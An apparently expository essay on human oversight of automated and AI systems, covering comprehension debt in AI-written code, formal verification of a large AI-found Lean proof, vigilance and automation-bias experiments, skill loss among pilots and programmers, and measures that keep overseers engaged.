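When an AI system writes the code, there may be no human author to ask about it. Programmers who use AI heavily have therefore returned to Naur's concern, often describing it as a kind of debt. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) credits Jason Gorman with the term "comprehension debt", for the understanding that a team puts off gaining as code accumulates but will eventually need to repair or change the system. Engineers can find "technical debt", the older term for shortcuts in the code itself, by inspecting the code, but a gap in understanding stays hidden until someone needs the missing knowledge.

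"Cognitive debt" has a similar meaning, although writers disagree about whether it belongs to individuals or teams. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies it to a team's shared understanding, and uses "intent debt" for missing records of what the system is for. Storey notes that gaps in shared understanding are not new, but that with AI they can grow faster and are harder to notice. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines the debt as the gap between what people understand and what their work requires them to understand. By that definition, a developer who cannot explain a function creates no debt if a colleague can explain it when necessary.

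An invented example shows how quickly a gap can open. A team writes 6,000 lines of code a week and has 20 hours a week to read them. At 12 seconds a line, its members can read 300 lines an hour, so they can read everything. They then start using AI agents, and output rises eightfold to 48,000 lines. Reading it all at the old pace would take 160 hours, but they still have 20. Whatever they do, the following must hold:

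share of lines read × seconds per line = 72,000 seconds ÷ 48,000 lines = 1.5 seconds.

They can read one-eighth of the lines at the old pace of 12 seconds each, half the lines for 3 seconds each, or every line for 1.5 seconds. If they keep to the old pace, 42,000 lines a week go unread, or 2.1 million over a working year of 50 weeks. Even if they then stopped writing code, they would need seven years to catch up.

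The shortage is partly a choice, because the team could hire four people to read code full time. Not every line needs 12 seconds of reading, and agents can help by explaining or reviewing code. But people who read only an eighth of the code have to decide which eighth matters, and that is hard when they do not understand the system.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured the effect on individuals. Each of 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short piece of Java code by hand and produced another with an AI chat assistant. They then searched for errors that the experimenters had planted in both pieces and in a third, unfamiliar one. On average they found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the AI-assisted code and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. Participants therefore still understood the AI-assisted code better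 than code they had never seen. The AI saved them about ten minutes of programming, while the later search took only 30 seconds longer, so their weaker understanding caused little delay on tasks this small. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self". However, each task needed only a single method, and the assistant was a modest chat model that did not work through whole projects as an agent does.

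For larger systems, most of the evidence is testimony. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mainly articles by practitioners. One described how a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Others recommended generating only as much code as one can review in a sitting, or refusing to release a change until someone can explain it. Tavantzis and colleagues did not try to estimate how common the problem is. Many of the sources were also responding to a February 2026 post by Storey, who co-wrote the review, so they are not fully independent.

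Some teams knowingly let their understanding of the code fall behind. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who accept working code before they understand it and hand later bugs back to an AI. The paper points out that this works around the gap in understanding without closing it and makes the team more dependent on AI. But if the AI keeps fixing the bugs correctly, the team may never need to understand the code.

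### Relying on things that nobody follows

People rely on many things they do not understand and usually come to no harm, so safety does not always require understanding. Few programmers read the machine instructions their compiler produces. People can buy bread without knowing anything about wheat futures, and no one person knows everything that goes into supplying a city with food.

An extreme case comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone reading 300 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need about 28 years to read it all.

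The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported that statement before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof.

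Independent proof checkers are an answer to Bainbridge's old question about who notices when an alarm system is not working. Lean depends on a small program, its kernel, to check every proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that running several independent checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. This precaution became more important in 2026, when people found a spate of such bugs with the help of powerful AI models. Breitner had written one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

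People came to understand the proof more slowly. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which would take the same reader around six weeks to read. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, but it still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true while this explanation of why was still incomplete.

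### What a check secures

The proof shows that checking can replace understanding for some purposes. But a check establishes only what someone has specified, and the Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to specify because its formal statement takes only a few lines and experts agree on what they mean.

Even a short formal statement can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a plausible formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The file still compiles, because compiling a statement does not prove it. Nobody could prove this false statement, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that made the theorem too weak would be more dangerous, because a valid proof of the wrong claim would pass every check.

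A correct formal proof may also cover less than people assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of those cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The Lean check establishes the formal theorem, but someone who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

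People can also fall behind on checking a specification as it grows. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Reading them at 300 lines an hour would take about 19 hours, yet the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important family of groups.

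A check is enough when people can read and agree on a statement of everything they need, and can trust the checker without trusting whoever did the work. The Riemann proof meets both conditions for anyone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, but someone who wants to use its ideas on another problem has to understand the argument.

A programming language's published definition specifies what a compiler should do, people test the compiler every day by using it on vast numbers of programs, and its developers can still explain how it works. Markets have no such specification, but someone who buys bread can judge it and go to another baker. Buyers check only what they notice and care about, so a bakery that pollutes a river may keep all its customers.

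Benefits software is much further from meeting the conditions. A computer could check that every payment follows the written rules, which would catch many errors, but not a sick-pay change that accidentally makes a family lose its housing payment, because the program would be following the rules exactly. Someone would first have to notice the interaction and specify that the family should keep its payment. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, the benefits rules may also change with the next budget, and then someone who still understands the system will have to work out what to check.

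## Laboratory experiments on people watching reliable automation

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They had extensive training and every reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His experiments began the laboratory study of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals over a long period.

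### Watching a clock hand

Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one each second, and had to report when it skipped a step. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, it skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. A half-hour break restored people's performance completely, and a telephone message encouraging them to try harder restored it for a while. Telling them to expect more signals once an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone had no effect.

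*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, puts the decline at about 10 percent after half an hour, with a slower fall over the rest of the two-hour session. Later studies repeatedly confirmed the pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

A count of missed signals cannot show whether people's senses have become duller, because misses also depend on how readily people report a signal. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. A person's sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions made by signals and by non-signals, measured in standard deviations. Their criterion is how strong an impression must be before they report a signal.

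Suppose *d*′ is 2, and someone reports anything at least one standard deviation above the average non-signal. They will catch 84% of signals and raise a false alarm on 16% of non-signals. If their sensitivity falls to 1, they will catch only 50% of signals, still with 16% false alarms. If their sensitivity stays at 2 but they raise their criterion to two standard deviations, they will also catch 50%, but with only 2% false alarms. Someone who keeps the original sensitivity and criterion but looks away half the time will catch 42%, with 8% false alarms. A researcher who assumed constant attention would wrongly infer from those last figures that this person had lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

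Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decline since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found that people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, and Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that people became less sensitive to signals. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, notes that lapses of attention such as daydreaming could produce much of the apparent loss of sensitivity. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that people often just become stricter, perhaps because they learn how rare the signals are. If so, part of the decline is a reasonable response to experience.

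### When a machine does the watching

Unlike Mackworth's participants, the 40 people in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had an automatic routine to help them detect system malfunctions. They flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions, and in the main experiment they also steered by hand and managed the fuel. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

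For some participants, the routine dealt with a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were much worse at catching the malfunctions the routine missed. Overall, they detected about 33% of them, compared with about 82% for people with variable reliability.

Some participants in the constant-reliability group used an automated routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so a near-perfect record cannot fully explain the results. The changes in reliability may have kept the other group alert.

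When monitoring was the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently, and variations in the automation's reliability made no difference. This seems to conflict with Mackworth's results, since his participants also had just one thing to watch. A likely reason for the difference is that a skipped step is over in a moment, whereas a bad gauge reading stays visible for several seconds, and people miss fewer signals when the signals last longer. But most overseers have other work to do. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

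### Silent faults and false prompts

People who rely too much on a machine may miss faults or follow its wrong advice. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that tested both kinds of error, known as errors of omission and commission. Eighty students did simulated flight tasks that included 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, each requiring a particular button press. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

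The aid said nothing about six events and gave a false prompt on six others. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same research, gives these averages:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| False prompts followed (of 6) | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

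The two groups faced the same six silent events, so this is good evidence that the aid itself caused the extra misses. Overestimating the aid's reliability does not seem to explain them, because students put it at about 81%, when the aid was 94% reliable at announcing events. Students who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still improved the overall score, which accounts of automation bias often leave out. It gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about 6 on the 12 where it went wrong. That is a gain of 0.127 per good event and a loss of 0.516 per bad one. If people had behaved in the same way whatever the error rate, the aid would have stopped being worthwhile once it was wrong on a share *w* of events, where

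0.127 × (1 − *w*) = 0.516 × *w*, so *w* ≈ 0.20.

The aid therefore helped as long as it was wrong on fewer than about one event in five. This threshold assumes that every error is equally serious, which might be reasonable for practice gauges but not for an engine fire.

Professional pilots also followed false prompts. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

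Adding a second person may not reduce errors much. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error, although the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to do. Teaching people about automation bias reduced the number of false prompts they followed, but not the number of events they missed when the automation gave no prompt. The 2010 review likewise concluded that automation bias affects experts and teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

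### Checking AI

Experiments with AI advice have found similar effects. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms that came with a rating supposedly produced by an AI. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

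Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Every doctor had AI advice, so the experiment measures the effect of bad advice compared with good advice and does not show how the doctors would have done alone. The model is much less capable than those of late 2026, but because the researchers planted the errors, the result depends less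 on the model's ability than on whether doctors notice a confident mistake.

An AI agent gives an overseer a plan to judge as well as a result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using agents for everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, and varied how much they took part in the planning and execution. The agents could work well when the plan was good and users were suitably involved in carrying it out, but people easily placed too much trust in plans that looked plausible. Mitchell and colleagues cite a similar habit among experienced programmers, who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

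An aid can also err by raising too many alarms. People who hear many false alarms tend to respond less readily to the next one, while people whose aid misses real threats tend to check more when it is silent. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 68 people used a collision aid for simulated drones that was prone to either false alarms or misses. According to the paper, nobody yet knew whether the difference in behavior came from people's trust in the aid or from one kind of error being easier to notice.

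### When checking less is sensible

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers interpreted missed failures. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may be poor design. Someone with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even a person who checks each one at the ideal rate will miss some faults. On this view, a miss is evidence of complacency only if the person looked less often than an ideal observer would have.

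The same reasoning shows when a single check is worth making. Let *p* be the chance that something has gone wrong, *q* the chance that a check catches it in time, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Checking is cheaper only if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a program pays suppliers and gets one payment in 2,000 wrong. Each error costs the firm €4,000. A five-minute check costs €3 of a clerk's time and catches 80% of errors. On average, a check saves 1/2,000 × 0.8 × €4,000 = €1.60, which is less than the €3 it costs, so it is sensible for the clerk to approve every payment unread. A clerk who handles 40 payments a day will see a wrong one about once every 50 working days.

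If the firm makes a million payments a year, that choice leaves 500 errors and loses €2 million. Checking everything would cost €3 million and save €1.6 million, so the firm is still right not to do it. A large total loss does not by itself prove that anyone was careless.

The answer changes if someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose each error also costs the supplier €6,000, perhaps because a small business cannot pay its staff on time. A check now saves €4 on average, and checking everything would prevent €4 million of harm for €3 million. But the firm itself still saves only €1.60 per check.

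The argument also depends on the clerk knowing the error rate. If the clerk has checked 300 payments and found no errors, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a clerk who catches 80% of errors would find none in 300 checks about 9% of the time, and a check would save €32. The clerk would need around 3,200 clean checks to be equally confident that checking was not worth the money. Payments the clerk approves without reading do not count towards that total, because the clerk would not notice an error in them.

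Finally, the formula treats each payment separately, but software often repeats its mistakes. Suppose a new fault corrupts one payment in a hundred until somebody notices. At 4,000 payments a day, the fault costs the firm €160,000 daily. Checking 100 random payments a day costs €300 and has a 55% chance of revealing the fault on the first day. Random checks can therefore be worthwhile even when checking every payment is not.

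*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a similar cost calculation to data from an earlier flight simulation. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

Skitka's students are harder to defend on these grounds, because they knew that the gauges were always right and believed that the aid often failed. Still, they took part as a course requirement and lost nothing if there was a crash on the screen, and no check is worth making if *L* is zero.

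### How much the machine does

Machines can take over different parts of a job. A ship's collision-avoidance system might display nearby vessels, work out which ones will pass too close, recommend a turn, or make the turn itself. Researchers say a system that does more of this work has a higher degree of automation.

*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and people's workload fell, though the effect on workload was less clear. But people had poorer situation awareness and coped worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when a system went from analysing information to choosing an action. On the ship, this is the step from warning about a vessel to recommending a turn. This may be because an officer who gets only the warning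 still has to think about where the other ship is going. The analysis summarised results by their statistical significance, so it shows the direction of the effects better than their size.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged this conclusion with studies of licensed operators in realistic nuclear control room simulators. They did not find the predicted trade-off and argued that a pattern seen in simplified laboratory tasks may not hold in complex work. Wickens and colleagues replied that the studies had not properly tested what happens when automation fails.

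Licensed operators on familiar equipment represent real overseers much better than students playing a desktop game do. But there are few such operators and simulator time is expensive, so these studies are usually small and could miss a real effect. The evidence for the trade-off is therefore reasonably good for simple tasks but unsettled for control rooms. The 2014 result is not strong enough to determine how much to automate in a power station.

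### When a lapse stops mattering

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, accept that people monitor reliable systems poorly. They argue that, with some exceptions, organisations should not use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a person at that particular kind of decision. If it is good enough, a lapse in monitoring does little harm. Lapses are dangerous when a system is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still needs to be checked.

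The detection rates in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment can illustrate this, although they come from one simulated cockpit. Suppose a person working alone makes 400 errors in 10,000 decisions and a system makes 1,000. An overseer who catches 82% of the system's errors leaves 180, which is better than the person alone. An overseer who catches only 33% leaves 670, which is worse. If a better system makes 100 errors, the attentive overseer leaves 18 and the inattentive one leaves 67. Inattention still lets 49 more errors through, but both totals are far below the person's 400.

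Attentive people can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. To meet the most demanding standard for oversight set by Gaube and colleagues, which they call synergy and in which people and AI together outperform either alone, an overseer must therefore know when not to intervene.

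Zerilli and colleagues' argument depends on someone establishing that the system is better, and on someone noticing if that changes. A system can also be better on average but worse at an uncommon kind of case, which is why they prefer to divide the work so that people keep the decisions they make better than the system does. Full automation is also often impractical in justice, business and healthcare, according to Romeo and Conti's (2025) systematic review of automation bias.

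### From an hour in the laboratory to years on the job

In Skitka's experiment, the aid went wrong 12 times in 67 minutes, whereas a well-run plant may go years between serious failures. Four half-hour sessions are long enough to show that people check less after 20 minutes, but too short to show whether the decline levels off after a month or how long a near miss keeps someone alert.

Professionals may do better than students, who have little practice and nothing to lose. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic. Their performance then held steady for the whole session. An operator who has seen a fault many times may recognise it with as little effort. But this would not help with a fault that nobody has seen before, and the wartime radar observers missed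 submarines despite their training and motivation.

The low rate of failures, however, suggests that real overseers would do worse. People detect frequent signals more accurately than rare ones. In several studies, people who had trained with frequent signals also did better later than people who had trained with rare ones, even when the later signals were rare for everyone. A job in which something goes wrong every other year gives people the less effective training.

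## Experiments on lost skill and on ways to keep overseers engaged

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what happens when people take over decisions that a machine has been making. Their participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to reach a decision, until the program failed and they had to decide alone. Participants took longer to decide when their situation awareness was poorer. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who is told which of two roads to take need not think about either, as they would if they had to choose.

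These participants still knew how to navigate but had lost track of the situation, which people can often recover from in minutes. Lost skill takes longer to rebuild and is harder to study, because researchers need people who have worked with automation for years or who are learning something for the first time.

### What airline pilots forget

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well. They were significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and doing mental calculations.

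Computers do much of the flying for airline pilots. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, switching off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which displays steering commands, turned off.

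The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. While approaching the airport area without either aid, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds and 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the computer that tracks the aircraft's position and moves it from one leg of the route to the next. Fifteen pilots still remembered how to tune the older radio equipment. But seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. Casner told Inside Science that without automation pilots have to build and keep updating a mental picture of the flight, which he called "flat-out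 intellectual work".

Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that announces them. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong. But when the altimeter on their own side gave false readings, only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In another test all the airspeed readings were wrong, and 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times. Most noticed the faults in time and eventually diagnosed them, but they were slow to work out what the readings meant.

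These pilots had mostly kept their manual skill, which Bainbridge had expected to fade and leave former experts clumsy at the controls. They were weaker at the thinking that goes with it. That is bad news for people who oversee software, because their work involves almost no manual skill.

People who supervise automation may not all lose skill equally. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the 16 pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the navigation computer was on and 5% when it was off, and pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with so few pilots the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight lose the skill of doing so. Alternatively, pilots who were never good at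 navigating may be more easily distracted from it.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and there was no comparison group who had flown without automation. The experiment therefore shows which skills were weak but not how much automation had weakened them. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better when the faults came, which counts against practice as the simplest remedy. Casner and colleagues suspect that such practice covers only a few familiar failures.

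### Learning a skill with an AI assistant

All 16 pilots had learned to navigate by the older method during their training. Someone who starts a job with AI tools may never learn to do the work without them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment on this with 52 programmers. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

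None of the participants had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Shen and Tamkin gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it and told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant, based on the older model GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

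InfoQ (2026) reports that people with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. This is 0.74 standard deviations, which means the average person without AI scored higher than roughly three-quarters of those who had it. Given the sample size, the true effect could plausibly be as small as 0.2 standard deviations or as large as 1.3.

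The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The time limit may have hidden part of the saving, because four people without the assistant did not finish the second task, while everyone with it did. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster. Many people without AI had struggled with ordinary Python syntax in the pilot, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main experiment. The time saved therefore seems to depend on how much routine difficulty the assistant removes.

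The largest gap was in debugging, the skill a person most needs to catch a machine's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more mistakes of their own to learn from. The typical participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

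| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
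| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the two people at the top and the four who had the assistant write everything began in nearly the same way and differed in whether they then asked about the code. Retyping the assistant's code by hand took more work than pasting it but made no noticeable difference to the scores.

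The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the average person without AI and took about as long, 22 minutes against 23. On this task, people who protected their learning in the most common way missed nearly all the time savings that AI could have offered.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they hand over, but argues in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that they may still learn more in total by completing more tasks. He points out that half the AI group retyped some or all of the generated code, and calculates that the rest were 25% faster than people without AI. A programmer who learned 75% as much per task would need to complete a third more tasks to break even. This is a fair point about learning over a career, but it helps less when one program breaks, because its overseer then needs to understand that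 specific program.

People took the quiz right after an hour's work, so it doesn't measure what they would remember a month later or learn in a year on the job. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because an agent needs even less from its user. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping AI out of the comparison group. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about 25% still did, so they moved to a platform where they could record screens. Other online experiments that compare people with and without AI may have the same problem and, if they don't monitor participants, will tend to underestimate the difference.

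The programming result fits a wider pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises controlled studies in which AI help raised people's immediate performance but left their later ability without it unchanged or lower, depending on how they worked with it. Shen and Tamkin cite two examples from office work. Wu and colleagues found that AI improved people's writing, but the improvement disappeared when they next wrote alone. Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants doing data science, who lost their new abilities when they lost the tool. In both cases people failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had.

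A 2025 essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT drew much more public attention. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that people who relied on a language model remembered less of their essays, were less mentally engaged and felt less ownership of the result. Recordings of brain activity also showed weaker connectivity between regions. But the experiment had only 54 participants, divided among three groups, and only 18 returned for the final session, in which people switched between writing with and without AI. The brain measure is also hard to interpret. Someone who lets a machine write does less mental work at the time, just as someone using a calculator does less arithmetic, but this doesn't show a lasting decline in ability.

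### Giving the task back for a while

If people stop watching because a machine does the work, one remedy is to give the work back to them from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants completed three half-hour sessions of simulated flight, much like those in the 1993 complacency experiment, while an automatic routine managed the engine gauges. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at noticing when the routine failed. One group then managed the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the routine took over again. In a second group, only people who had monitored poorly did so. A comparison group kept the automation throughout.

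Both groups that had taken a turn at the task then detected significantly more failures than before. The turn required ten minutes of extra work in an hour and a half. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after that turn, so it doesn't show how often people would need another.

Later research supports the general idea, with a modest average effect. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies in which control shifted between person and machine, and compared the results with those for fixed automation or manual work. Shifting control improved measures of safety, such as noticing critical events and recovering from failures, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.55. At 0.30, the average person with shifting control would do better than about 62% of people without it. People also found the work less demanding. These are rounded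 averages over very different tasks, from drone control to factory work, so they are a rough guide at best.

Johnson found the largest gains when control shifted in response to the person's state, such as a heavy workload, and the smallest and least consistent when it shifted in response to their performance. That seems to conflict with the 1996 experiment, where the performance-based version worked. The direction of the shift may explain the difference. A machine that takes over after a mistake can make people anxious or annoyed, and takes away their chance to correct it, whereas the 1996 experiment gave people more to do when they monitored badly. Unexpected switches are also risky, because a person may assume that the machine still has control and fail to step in.

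None of this shows that taking turns preserves skill. Only two of Johnson's 35 studies had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between shifting and fixed automation, and the other found slightly worse manual performance after shifting automation. None of the 35 followed people over the long term. Ten minutes at the gauges evidently reminds people to look at them, but keeping up a skill like navigation probably takes longer and harder practice.

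### Making people check

Managers often try to improve checking by holding someone responsible for the result, and there is some evidence that this works. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of this kind. It matters what people are accountable for, because a clerk whose manager counts approvals per hour is also accountable but has an incentive to check less.

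Another approach is to let people see the machine fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who saw a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked the program's advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. This is encouraging for planting errors in real work, where seeing errors more often might also keep people more alert. But unlike errors in training, errors planted in live work could hurt someone, so the organisation has to remove every one that its overseers miss.

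A third method asks for the person's own judgement before showing the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two related designs, in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Together, the three designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when the advice and an explanation appeared straight away. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the least help.

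Explanations on their own have a mixed record. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In maze-solving experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check, for instance when the maze was hard and the explanation showed the route clearly. This agrees with the earlier calculation of when a check is worth making, because a drawing of the route reduces the effort of checking it. A fluent paragraph about why the route is good doesn't reduce that effort, and may persuade the reader that there is no need to check.

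### Proposals for AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues have drawn on this research to propose more than twenty measures for people who oversee AI agents. Their paper does not report trials of these measures.

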